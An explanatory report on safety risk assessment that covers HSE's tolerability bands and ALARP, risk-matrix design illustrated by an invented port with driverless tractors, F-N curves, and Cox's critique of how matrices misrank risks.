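# Risk matrices, ALARP and the problem of showing that a catastrophe is very unlikely

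## The three bands of risk and where they come from

Safety engineers have a standard way of deciding whether a plant, vehicle or machine is safe enough. They list the accidents that could happen, estimate how severe and how frequent each would be, and use a table called a risk matrix to sort them into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. The three bands took their present form in the regulation of nuclear power in Britain, and other industries have since adopted them.

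The method is easiest to apply where accidents are common enough to count. It is harder to apply to a claim that a catastrophe will happen less than once in a million years, because nobody can observe the system for long enough to check. It is harder still where safety depends on software that learned its behaviour from examples.

### Hazards, accidents and two kinds of risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a loose carpet at the top of a staircase. An accident is the harmful event, such as somebody tripping on the carpet and falling down the stairs. Severity is the amount of harm the accident does, which for a fall ranges from a bruise to a broken neck. Frequency is how often the accident happens, perhaps once in ten years in a given house. Risk combines frequency and severity. A householder who considered only frequency would wrongly give priority to preventing a toe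 stubbed every week over a fatal fall once in a thousand years.

How a hazard is defined is partly a matter of convenience, as Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), concedes in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). With a flammable liquid, one could argue that the hazard is the liquid's chemistry and that storing it is incidental. HSE prefers to start from the storage, because that points to things a site can do, such as keeping less of the liquid, keeping a safer one, or using better tanks. By the same reasoning, it is better to define a moving vehicle's hazard as "heading towards a person it has not detected" than as "weighs thirty tonnes", since brakes and sensors cannot change the weight.

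Individual risk is the yearly probability that a particular exposed person dies. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) uses hang-gliding to show why exposure matters. A national average risk of one in twenty million would be meaningless, because nearly everyone included in it never goes hang-gliding. People who do need a figure calculated only for hang-gliders.

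Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill a given number of people or more. For example, even if each passenger's chance of dying in a coach crash is tiny, a country may still want to know how often to expect a crash that kills thirty or more people.

People who assess risk for a living sometimes confuse individual and societal risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, collected errors they had met as consultants to hazardous industries. One was the belief that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is tolerable for one person, the figure for ten people must be 1 in a million. This is wrong because the individual risk a person may bear does not depend on how many others are exposed. They also point out that individual risk is a sum over every hazard the person meets, so it cannot be calculated from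 a single accident scenario. They calculate societal risk as the number of deaths multiplied by the frequency, which gives expected deaths a year but does not distinguish a hundred small accidents from one enormous one. Anyone reading a risk assessment therefore needs to check which meaning of societal risk its author had in mind.

### The three regions and their figures

HSE draws its framework as a triangle in which risk rises from bottom to top. An activity in the dark zone at the top must change to bring its risk down, or stop, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. The light zone at the bottom contains risks comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and the regulator does not usually ask for these to be reduced further.

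The tolerable region lies between them, and most of the argument is about risks that fall there. People put up with these risks for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, on three conditions. Somebody must assess the risk on the best available evidence and choose controls accordingly, the remaining risk must be ALARP, and somebody must check later that it still is, since a measure that was impossible ten years ago may now be cheap. "Tolerable" is therefore a weaker word than "acceptable" in HSE's usage, because a tolerable risk must be kept under review and cut further whenever possible, while an acceptable one is taken pretty well as it is.

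In the nuclear document, HSE held that the regulator need not press for improvement in the bottom region, provided it was satisfied that the plant would actually achieve such low levels of risk. By 2001, HSE had added that employers must still reduce these risks wherever reasonably practicable.

Each region is based on a different idea of fairness. The upper limit is based on equity, meaning that every individual is entitled to some minimum of protection, however much other people would benefit from overriding it. Below that limit, decisions depend mainly on weighing costs against benefits. Good engineering practice applies throughout. HSE combined these approaches because each has a flaw when used alone. Cost-benefit reasoning sets no ceiling on what one person may have to bear. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would, in HSE's example, require furniture factories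 to be as clean as factories that produce medicines.

The boundaries between the bands are expressed as an individual's annual risk of death. The unacceptable region starts at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. The boundary of the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million for both groups.

HSE based these numbers on the risks people already accepted. Its 1992 revision observed that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers ran a higher risk. The public's limit is ten times stricter and happens to match the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which does not change how anybody behaves.

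This standard is based on the risks people in Britain ran in the 1980s, but the fact that miners and roofers bore a certain risk does not show that they should have. In 2001 HSE acknowledged that the limits "rarely bite", and gave the actual yearly death rates for 1999/2000: about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and forestry, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. These rates are so far below the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 that meeting it is little evidence that a workplace is safe.

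HSE has a single numerical criterion for societal risk. It regards an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risk from those installations to be only just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the figure only to major industrial sites and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

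None of this is law. HSE calls the numbers "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and a court would ask whether an employer had done what was reasonably practicable. But the numbers are more binding in practice than that suggests. Stanley and colleagues report that chemical sites with their own criteria usually have to show that those criteria are at least as strict as HSE's.

### From a mine road to a general framework

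The middle band is older than the other two. In 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline to act only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

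In 1972 a committee on British health and safety law, chaired by Lord Robens, concluded that adding more detailed rules and more inspectors would not make workplaces safe. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 therefore extended that test beyond the mines. It put broad duties on whoever creates a risk, and qualified many of them with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats that phrase and ALARP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. By the mid-1970s, then, Britain had a general duty to weigh risk against cost, but no published view of when a risk was too high to be weighed at all or too low to bother with.

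Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. He thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE recalled that, until then, experts had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as their own business, and some believed that discussing it openly would only provoke objections. HSE responded to Layfield with its 1988 document on nuclear power stations. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal account, the HSE official Holmes sees the document's main achievement as getting away from the premise that things are either safe or not safe.

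Michael Barnes QC soon challenged these figures in another inquiry, which examined plans for a nuclear station at Hinkley Point. He wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the public and an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers at the plant. In the 1992 revision, HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk that any member of the public should bear from any large industrial plant, and used Barnes's stricter limit for the public as a benchmark only for new nuclear stations. It declined to make the workers' average a standard of tolerability, arguing that a plant could lower its average by counting staff who never go near the danger.

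By then inspectors were already applying the approach to other major industrial risks. In 1999 HSE proposed extending the framework to everything covered by the 1974 Act. It received over 150 responses and issued the final version in 2001. HSE said the consultation identified no field in which the proposed criteria would cause difficulties. The document is still on the reading list in HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management*.

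The argument over who should set the standard has recently reopened in British nuclear regulation, where it began. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) found the regulation overly conservative and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. Ministers accepted the finding in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), and a statement to the UK Parliament promised an expert panel on how the nuclear industry interprets the framework. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that some of the promised clarifications, including ones on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late by the end of September.

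### A port with driverless tractors

An example with invented numbers shows how the figures work. A container port runs 20 driverless yard tractors, which together work 100,000 hours a year. Each has a pedestrian detector, which is software trained on example images to recognise people. The detector must trigger the brakes when somebody is in the tractor's path.

Engineers call an occasion on which a safety function has to act a demand. The port's detectors face 1,000 demands a year, or one for every hundred hours of driving. Write *p* for the probability that the detector misses the person. One miss in five kills, and 50 workers share the exposure equally. Then:

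- deaths a year = 1,000 × *p* × 1/5 = 200*p*
- individual risk for each worker = 200*p* ÷ 50 = 4*p*

| Miss probability *p* | Deaths a year | Individual risk a year | Region for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 4 in 1,000 | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.05 | 1 in 1,000 | At the upper limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 4 in 10,000 | Tolerable if ALARP |
| 1 in 4 million | 0.00005 | 1 in a million | At the edge of broadly acceptable |

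With a detector that catches 9,999 people out of 10,000, this port would still have one death in fifty years on average, and each worker would face a yearly risk of death of 4 in 10,000. That is inside the middle band, so the port may run the tractors only if it can show that the risk is ALARP. The risk is also about five times the death rate that HSE gave for agriculture and forestry, and it comes from only one hazard. The workers' other risks, such as falling from ladders or walking under a crane, count towards the same limit.

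The result also depends heavily on assuming that all 50 workers are equally exposed. If ten of them do all the work near moving tractors, the expected number of deaths is still 0.02 a year, but each of the ten runs a risk of 2 in 1,000, twice the limit. Adding 150 office staff to the calculation would lower the average to 1 in 10,000 without making anyone safer. HSE objected to Barnes's average for this reason.

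The limit also depends on who is at risk. If a public footpath crossed the yard and one walker met the tractors as often as a worker does, the walker's risk of 4 in 10,000 would be four times the limit for the public. The criterion for societal risk is barely relevant here, because missing a pedestrian normally causes one death, and no plausible failure of a single detector would kill fifty people at once.

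The port would need a miss probability of 1 in 4 million to bring its workers' risk down to the broadly acceptable level. At 1,000 demands a year, a detector that good would miss one person every 4,000 years on average.

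## Building a risk matrix and setting its bands

The port's calculation covered one accident, a tractor striking a person whom its detector had missed. A real port has dozens of possible accidents, including falls from ladders, dropped containers and leaks of toxic gas, and nobody has time to analyse them all equally closely. A risk matrix sorts them into classes. Its rows are bands of frequency, its columns are bands of severity, and the class in each cell determines what managers must do. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* advises setting one up early in a project to sort risks roughly, then using it again later to decide which risks senior managers need to see.

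### Listing the accidents

The Ministry points out that only accidents belong in the table, although people often call it a hazard matrix. Some events could be either a hazard or the consequence of one. *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2023), a guide from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the example of an engine shutdown in flight.

The port must next choose how finely to divide accidents into entries. It could list "tractor strikes pedestrian" once, or 20 times, once per tractor. There is no single correct level of detail, but splitting an accident makes each entry look less risky, so the port should choose the level before it knows the results. A sensible rule is to group accidents that the same safeguards would prevent into one entry.

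The same kind of accident can have different outcomes. With a detector that misses one person in 10,000, the port has 0.02 fatal strikes a year and 0.08 non-fatal ones, all of which may cause serious injuries. The port can enter these as two lines, so it doesn't have to pick one "typical" severity for a strike.

Very rare accidents tend to be left off hazard lists because nobody has seen one. The International Maritime Organization uses a method called Formal Safety Assessment (FSA) to help write shipping rules. *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024), a joint proposal from Germany and IACS, an association of the bodies that certify ships, would add a paragraph requiring analysts to assess catastrophes for which no historical data exist, however low their expected frequency.

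### Fixing the unit of exposure

A frequency means nothing until somebody says what it is per. Here is the same fatal strike at the invented port, in four units:

| Unit | Frequency of a fatal strike |
|---|---|
| Per year, whole port | 0.02 |
| Per year, one tractor | 0.001 |
| Per hour of driving | 0.0000002 |
| Per demand on the detector | 0.00002 |

If the port bought another 20 tractors and worked them just as hard, the first figure would double to 0.04 and the bottom three would stay the same. The risk to each of the 50 workers would also double. The port needs the first unit because the limits on individual risk apply to a person over a year.

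Published standards have not always made clear whether a band's probability applies to one item or a whole fleet. In MIL-STD-882, the American military's system safety standard, the probabilities attached to the bands in edition D are for an individual item, such as one aircraft. Edition C left this unspecified, and for a fleet of a thousand aircraft the two readings differ by a factor of a thousand.

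Copying a matrix from another organisation causes the same problem, and ICAO lists it among the faults that inspectors often find. One of ICAO's sample tables equates "once per day" with one flight in 1,100, which fits an airline that flies about 1,100 times a day. If a small operator with 11 flights a day borrowed the phrase, it would mean one flight in 11.

### Choosing the bands

Each axis usually has three to eight bands, which can be defined by words ("remote"), words tied to an example ("once a year on one site"), or numbers. ICAO advises against using only three bands per axis, because too many risks fall into the uncertain middle.

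Severity bands defined in words can leave gaps. In ICAO's example table, the top band covers a destroyed aircraft and multiple deaths, and the next one down covers serious injury, so a single death fits neither. The maritime scale has a band for a single death. The port's most likely serious accident kills one person, so the port needs a scale like the maritime one.

Engineers usually make each band ten times as large as the one before. This lets seven rows run from several times a year to once in 100,000 years, and the estimates are seldom good enough to justify finer steps. It also makes the arithmetic simple, as the maritime index shows. Germany and IACS proposed adding a formula for each of its two parts to the example tables in the guidelines, with logarithms to base ten:

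- severity index = 3 + log *S*, where *S* is the number of deaths, counting injuries as fractions of a death
- frequency index = 6 + log *F*, where *F* is the number of occurrences per ship per year

In the guidelines' own matrix, which the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, the risk index in each cell is the sum of the severity and frequency indices. With these formulas, that sum equals 9 + log(*S* × *F*).

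An accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 ship-years has a severity index of 4 and a frequency index of 3, so its risk index is 7. An accident that kills one person once in 100 ship-years has a severity index of 3 and a frequency index of 4, so its risk index is also 7. Both cause an average of 0.01 deaths per ship-year. Adding the indices works because they are logarithmic, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. If somebody numbers the rows and columns from 1 to 5 without a constant ratio between the bands, the sums don't correspond to average deaths in this way.

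The index tables are older than this proposal. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) traces the method to a British submission of 1993 and notes that two IMO committees have now approved another revision of the guidelines.

The two ships' accidents also show why cells of equal risk lie along a diagonal of the matrix. Moving one column towards greater severity multiplies the deaths by ten, and moving one row towards lower frequency divides the occurrences by ten, so doing both leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged.

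Tenfold bands make a matrix coarse. Consider a cell for accidents that kill between 1 and 10 people and happen between 0.001 and 0.01 times a year. The expected toll within that cell ranges from 1 × 0.001 = 0.001 deaths a year to 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, a factor of 100. The UK Ministry of Defence concludes that a matrix can show large differences in risk but cannot show whether a system meets a numerical target. Wider bands make the cells even coarser. In MIL-STD-882D, "remote" ran from one in a million to one in a thousand, so even with tenfold severity bands a cell in that row would span a factor of 10,000.

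### Colouring the cells

Two military standards, Britain's Def Stan 00-56 (Issue 2) and MIL-STD-882E (the edition now in force), have risk matrices with the same column names and nearly the same row names. In each cell of the table below, the letter is the Def Stan 00-56 class, from A (most serious) to D (least), and the word comes from MIL-STD-882E. A row name that appears in both standards may not mean the same frequency in each.

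| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | A / High | A / High | A / Serious | B / Medium |
| Probable | A / High | A / High | B / Serious | C / Medium |
| Occasional | A / High | B / Serious | C / Medium | C / Low |
| Remote | B / Serious | C / Medium | C / Medium | D / Low |
| Improbable | C / Medium | C / Medium | D / Medium | D / Low |
| Incredible (British only) | C | D | D | D |

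In the British matrix, every diagonal from lower left to upper right carries a single letter, as one would expect if the designer considered only severity multiplied by frequency. The American classes give extra weight to severity. An occasional catastrophe is High, for instance, while a frequent marginal accident on the same diagonal is only Serious.

ICAO's example matrix has five rows and five columns, and classes each cell as intolerable, tolerable or acceptable. Cells on the same diagonal share a class, with one exception. An extremely improbable "hazardous" accident is acceptable, while an improbable "major" one, on the same diagonal, is only tolerable. Because ICAO defines the bands in words, there is no way to tell whether the exception is a mistake or deliberate.

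None of the three matrices puts a catastrophe in the lowest class, however rare it is. This could reflect a principle that somebody should always keep an eye on a possible catastrophe, or it could be an accident of layout. The lowest row of a matrix has no minimum frequency, so it groups events expected once in 100,000 years with events expected once in a billion years. If the British table had a seventh row and the pattern continued, the rarest catastrophes would be in class D.

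The rules on who may change a matrix's colours vary. American defence programmes must use the standard's own tables unless they get formal approval for a tailored version derived from them, according to a US Air Force briefing (2014). ICAO lets each organisation's top management decide, and describes the coloured zones as that organisation's "risk appetite". That phrase suits financial losses better than deaths. In HSE's framework, the upper limit protects the person at risk, so an employer cannot raise it to suit its own appetite for risk.

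### Setting the port's boundaries

Stanley and colleagues calculate average individual risk by multiplying the deaths per accident by its frequency, then dividing by the number of people who share the exposure. Turning the formula round gives the boundaries for accidents that kill one person at the port:

- upper boundary = 50 workers × 1/1,000 = 0.05 deaths a year
- lower boundary = 50 workers × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00005 deaths a year

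The tractors' 0.02 deaths a year falls between the two, so the accident is tolerable if ALARP.

This works only for the single-death column. Stanley and colleagues list calibrating a whole matrix from individual risk as a common mistake, because individual risk has only one severity, the death of that person. A worker's own chance of dying can be the same whether an accident kills him alone or with a hundred others.

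The division by 50 also relies on equal exposure. Stanley and colleagues describe an accident that kills six operators and four maintenance technicians. There are 30 operators, who take turns on shift, but only eight technicians. In such an accident, each operator has a 6 in 30 chance of dying and each technician a 4 in 8 chance, so the boundary has to protect the technicians.

Even with equal exposure, 0.05 is too high a limit for the tractors alone, because the workers' other risks count towards the same limit. The chemical industry usually divides the limit by ten, assuming that a site has about ten comparable accidents. Doing the same at the port lowers the upper boundary for each accident type to 0.005 and the lower one to 0.000005. With no change in the yard, the tractor accident stays at 0.02, but this is now four times the upper limit and therefore unacceptable.

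This result is suspect because it depends so heavily on dividing the limit by a round number. Stanley and colleagues call the tenfold division "very generic" and expect that it will not fit many sites. The shares also need not be equal. If tractors are the port's main danger, the port could give them half the limit, 0.025, and leave the other half to the other nine accident types. The tractors would then pass. This is legitimate if the shares add up to no more than 0.05 and the port sets them before it sees the estimates. If it chose them afterwards, it could make almost any accident type pass. The example below keeps the equal shares.

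### Accidents that kill many people

For larger accidents, engineers draw an F-N curve. It plots, for each number of deaths *N*, the yearly frequency *F* of all accidents that kill *N* people or more. Suppose the port has two other fatal accidents: a crane collapse that kills 5 people, with a frequency of 0.0002 a year, and a gas leak that kills 60, with a frequency of 0.00002. These figures are invented too. The curve is built from the right:

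| Deaths *N* or more | Frequency *F* at the port | HSE's line for major hazard sites |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.00002 | 0.00017 |
| 5 | 0.00022 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.02022 | 0.01 |

The last column extends HSE's single criterion of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 people or more. According to Stanley and colleagues, in its 2012 guidance for major chemical sites, HSE drew a line through that point with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes, along which *F* × *N* is always 0.01. HSE calls risks above this line "uncomfortably high". A second line, a hundred times lower, marks the top of the broadly acceptable region. Stanley and colleagues suspect that HSE avoided the word "intolerable" because its policy is not to enforce reductions in such risks.

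The port's curve is well below the upper line for large accidents and above it for single deaths. HSE did not draw that line for tractor yards, so the comparison does not establish whether the port's risk is tolerable. It does show that the choice of criterion matters, since 0.02 was inside the middle band when the limit came from individual risk.

Stanley and colleagues then derive targets for single accident scenarios at chemical sites. For an existing site, they start midway between the two lines, at 1 in 1,000 a year for one death, and divide by ten to leave room for other accidents, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. For a new site, they start from the lower line instead and get 1 in 100,000 a year. Each target is ten times stricter for ten deaths. They do not recommend such simple methods for accidents that could kill more than ten people, which they think need a fuller quantitative analysis.

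The choice of slope for the line depends on how much extra weight to give deaths that happen together. HSE's line has a slope of −1, which gives them no extra weight: an accident with 100 deaths may happen a hundredth as often as one with a single death. A slope of −2, which Dutch guidelines for sites that handle dangerous substances have used, would allow the larger accident only one ten-thousandth as often.

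The argument for the neutral slope is that each victim loses the same thing whether he dies alone or with others. An extra penalty for large accidents moves money towards preventing them, and more people die if that money would have prevented more deaths in small accidents. The argument for a steeper slope is that a disaster, besides killing people, can empty a town, end an industry or destroy trust in a regulator. British practice follows this second argument to a small extent. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazards, gives more weight to consequences such as a large explosion in a built-up area, and allows inspectors to consider nearby schools and hospitals.

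Much of the disagreement goes away if analysts count the wider damage separately. An assessor who believes that a gas leak would close the port for a year can add that loss to the consequences, where others can check it. Steepening the line instead gives the same hidden extra weight to every large accident, including those with no wider effects.

A slope of −1 is not quite neutral either, because sites with very different numbers of expected deaths can meet the same criterion. A site whose only possible accident kills one person reaches HSE's upper line at 0.01 expected deaths a year. A site whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths has over seven times as many, about 0.075 a year (the sum of 0.01/*N* for every *N* from 1 to 1,000). Anyone who uses an F-N curve should therefore calculate the expected deaths as well.

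To complete its matrix, the port starts from the shared single-death boundaries of 0.005 and 0.000005 and makes them ten times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. A serious injury counts as a tenth of a death, the weight that both Stanley and colleagues and the maritime tables use. Each column uses the limit for its worst accident, so an accident with 11 deaths gets the same limit as one with 100. U means unacceptable, T means tolerable if ALARP, and B means broadly acceptable.

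| Frequency, whole port | Serious injury | 1 death | 2–10 deaths | 11–100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than once in 20 years | U | U | U | U |
| Once in 20 to 200 years | T | U | U | U |
| Once in 200 to 2,000 years | T | T | U | U |
| Once in 2,000 to 20,000 years | T | T | T | U |
| Once in 20,000 to 200,000 years | B | T | T | T |
| Once in 200,000 to 2 million years | B | B | T | T |
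| Less than once in 2 million years | B | B | B | T |

The rows break at 20, 200 and 2,000 years because the port's limits fall there. If the breaks were at 10, 100 and 1,000 years, every limit would fall inside a cell. The last column's limit for one accident type is once in 20,000 years. This is consistent with HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, which is once in 5,000 years for the whole site, because four accident types at the column's limit would together reach that frequency.

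### Attaching a rule and a signature

The coloured bands of a risk matrix affect decisions only if each band is tied to a required action. In ICAO's example, an organisation must reduce an intolerable risk immediately or stop the activity, a tolerable risk may need a management decision, and an acceptable risk needs no further measures. Rules can be more precise. ICAO suggests that an airline might accept a risk in one cell for a month or 50 flying hours, with extra precautions in place, and a risk in another cell only after its safety review board has formally agreed.

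Whoever signs to accept a risk should be senior enough to stop the work or pay for a change. The US Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) refers to separate Defense Department instructions that define who may accept a risk. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Risk Acceptance* (2022), a safety panel endorses the evidence, the project's safety manager authorises it, and a person with formally delegated responsibility for safety accepts it. The procedure does not allow a tight project budget as a reason for accepting a risk as ALARP.

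The same procedure requires managers to review the system's total risk as well as each accident in it. A matrix cannot show the total because it rates one accident at a time. Ten accidents could each fall just inside the port's middle band and together reach the workers' risk limit.

### Placing each accident

The port enters its estimates only at this point. They can come from expert judgement, accident records or a model of how failures combine, and each source needs checking. Records from yards with human drivers are little evidence of how often a learned detector misses people. Germany and IACS want analysts to consider whether recent changes in design or operation have made old data invalid. They also suggest that a risk model should normally give a higher figure than the accident records, because some accidents go unreported.

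HSE warns its inspectors that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests plotting each accident with error bars. At 0.02 a year, the fatal tractor strike falls in the second row of the single-death column, where the risk is unacceptable. With a factor of ten either way, its bar runs from 0.002, in the third row and the tolerable band, to 0.2, in the first row. The port cannot use the lower end to justify carrying on, because the upper end is just as consistent with what it knows. Where uncertainty is this large, HSE expects employers to adopt any measure that looks reasonable on its face.

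Suppose the port decides to train all 50 workers to keep out of the tractors' lanes. Under ICAO's rule, the port can move the accident down a row only after every worker has finished the training, not when it approves the course.

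## Where risk matrices mislead and how to guard against it

The port's matrix can rank two accidents in the wrong order even if every estimate behind it is correct. Each cell covers a range of risks, and the ranges of cells in different classes overlap. In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) concluded that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%.

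### Cox's three rules

Cox takes risk to be frequency multiplied by severity, and measures each on a scale from 0 to 1. Red marks the highest class, green the lowest, and yellow anything between. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through the proofs, explains the three rules he wants a matrix to obey:

- **Weak consistency:** every point in a red cell represents a greater risk than every point in a green cell.
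- **Betweenness:** a line that rises in both frequency and severity, from a green cell to a red one, must pass through a cell of another colour. A slight worsening therefore cannot turn green into red.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, as far as a grid allows.

A grid cannot fully satisfy the last rule. Lines of equal risk curve downward from left to right, but cell edges are horizontal or vertical, so most cells contain different levels of risk. Cox therefore applies the rule only to red and green. For example, a cell must be red if it contains risks as high as those in other red cells and none as low as those in any green cell.

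Weak consistency implies that no red cell can share an edge with a green one. Suppose both cells cover frequencies from 0.5 to 0.75, while the green cell covers severities from 0.25 to 0.5 and the red cell covers severities from 0.5 to 0.75. An accident near the top right of the green cell has a risk of 0.74 × 0.49 = 0.36. An accident near the bottom left of the red cell has a risk of only 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26.

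A red cell also cannot lie in the left column or the bottom row. The left column includes severities down to zero, so each of its cells contains some risks close to zero, however high the frequency. Some of those risks are smaller than some risks in the green cell at the bottom left. The same argument applies to the bottom row, where frequency goes down to zero.

Together, the three rules leave a designer almost no choice. The whole left column and bottom row must be green, and the next column and row can't contain red. A three-by-three matrix has exactly one permitted colouring, with five green cells, three yellow ones and a red one at the top right. A four-by-four matrix also has only one, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reports that Cox found two permitted colourings for a five-by-five matrix. A two-by-two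 matrix cannot satisfy betweenness.

The rule that the bottom row must be green means that a sufficiently rare catastrophe gets the lowest class. The British, American and ICAO matrices all break it. If their designers did so deliberately, they were not measuring risk as frequency multiplied by severity, and users need to know that.

The ban on red in the left column depends on the severity scale starting at zero. The port's scale starts at a serious injury, which counts as a tenth of a death, so its matrix can have an unacceptable cell in that column and still be weakly consistent. The smallest risk in any of its unacceptable cells is 11 deaths once in 20,000 years, or 0.00055 expected deaths a year. The largest risk in any broadly acceptable cell is 0.000005. Anyone can check a numerical matrix by comparing the smallest risk in the top class with the largest in the bottom class.

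### Smaller risks in higher classes

The port's matrix passes that check, but its middle class still overlaps with both of the others. For example, an invented accident that kills 12 people once in 12,000 years causes 0.001 expected deaths a year, and the matrix classes it as unacceptable. Another invented accident that kills one person once in 250 years causes 0.004 expected deaths a year, but the matrix classes it as tolerable if ALARP. The smaller risk gets the higher class because the port gave the whole column for 11 to 100 deaths a limit strict enough for 100 deaths. Narrower severity bands would reduce the error.

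Bands with no upper limit cause larger errors. Krisper repeats an example of Cox's that uses MIL-STD-882C. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, so the matrix doesn't distinguish between their frequencies. The one-ounce leak has negligible severity and is rated a medium risk, while the ten-pound leak is rated high. But the one-ounce leak spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, over five times as much as the other.

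Risk matrices can give very different risks the same rating, a problem known as range compression. Signs of it are many accidents in one cell, or any accident in an open-ended band. The remedy is to record each accident's estimated frequency and severity next to its rating, so that readers can multiply them.

The errors are worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, that is, when frequent accidents are mild and severe ones are rare. Suppose the port also has a two-by-two matrix for property damage, in which a frequency above 5 a year is high and so is a loss above £5,000. An accident is a medium risk if one of the two is high and a low risk if neither is.

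| Accident (invented) | Times a year | Loss each time | Class | Loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped mirror | 7 | £500 | Medium | £3,500 |
| Dented container | 4 | £3,500 | Low | £14,000 |
| Broken barrier | 3 | £4,500 | Low | £13,500 |
| Damaged gate | 0.5 | £7,000 | Medium | £3,500 |

Every low risk in the table costs about four times as much a year as every medium one. Cox calls a matrix in this situation "worse than useless", because a manager who trusted the classes would get all four comparisons between a low and a medium risk wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

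The matrix goes wrong on accidents with a moderate frequency and a moderate loss, because their product is large although neither number is high enough to attract attention. Negative correlation between frequency and severity does not always cause this much error, but Eight to Late points out that frequent minor accidents and rare major ones commonly occur together. Tenfold bands on both axes help, because the class boundaries can then follow the diagonal lines of equal risk. A simple test is to sort the accidents by frequency multiplied by severity and check whether the classes come out in the same order.

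### Arithmetic on rank numbers

Many organisations number the frequency and severity bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score. But the numbers only rank the bands. Events in frequency band 4 aren't necessarily twice as frequent as those in band 2, so the product has no definite meaning. The software company Wolters Kluwer (2022) cites a matrix from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority in which a nuisance that is likely to occur many times scores 10 and a possible accident with serious injuries scores 9.

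Even the direction of the numbering can change which accident ranks first. Suppose that, on five-point scales where 5 is worst, accident X has a frequency of 5 and a severity of 1, while accident Y has a frequency of 3 and a severity of 2. Multiplying frequency by severity gives X a score of 5 and Y a score of 6, so Y ranks first. Reversing both scales so that 1 is worst gives X a score of 1 × 5 = 5 and Y a score of 3 × 4 = 12. Lower scores are now worse, so X ranks first.

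Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel identified this flaw when they reviewed how the oil industry uses matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* summarises their work. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They removed 120 published before 2000, then kept the 68 that promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use. Removing repeated examples left 30.

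Most of the 30 matrices had inconsistent colours, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. Five numbered their scales downwards and the rest upwards. Thomas and his co-authors also showed that small changes in where the bands begin and end can greatly change the ranking. One matrix had a top band for losses above $20 million, so a loss of just over $20 million fell in the same band as one of $50 billion.

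This sample shows what engineers published as good practice, which may differ from what their companies did. The reviewers also looked for published scientific studies showing that matrices improve decisions about risk, and found none. The benefit is therefore unproven, but this does not show that companies would have decided better without a matrix.

Krisper collected 24 problems and grouped them by the stage at which they arise:

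- When choosing what to rate, assessors may leave out a factor, or include two that are correlated.
- When rating, they may disagree about vague bands, avoid the ends of the scale, or lose track of how uncertain they were.
- When combining ratings, they do arithmetic on numbers that only show order.
- When ranking the results, they use arbitrary thresholds and cannot separate accidents with equal scores.
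- When deciding, they may trust a method merely because it looks established, and years may pass before an accident shows them that a rating was wrong.

To check for problems with the arithmetic, the port can reverse the numbering or move each band's edges by a fifth, and see whether the ranking of its accidents changes. If it wants a score, it can use the logarithmic maritime index instead.

### How people read and fill in a matrix

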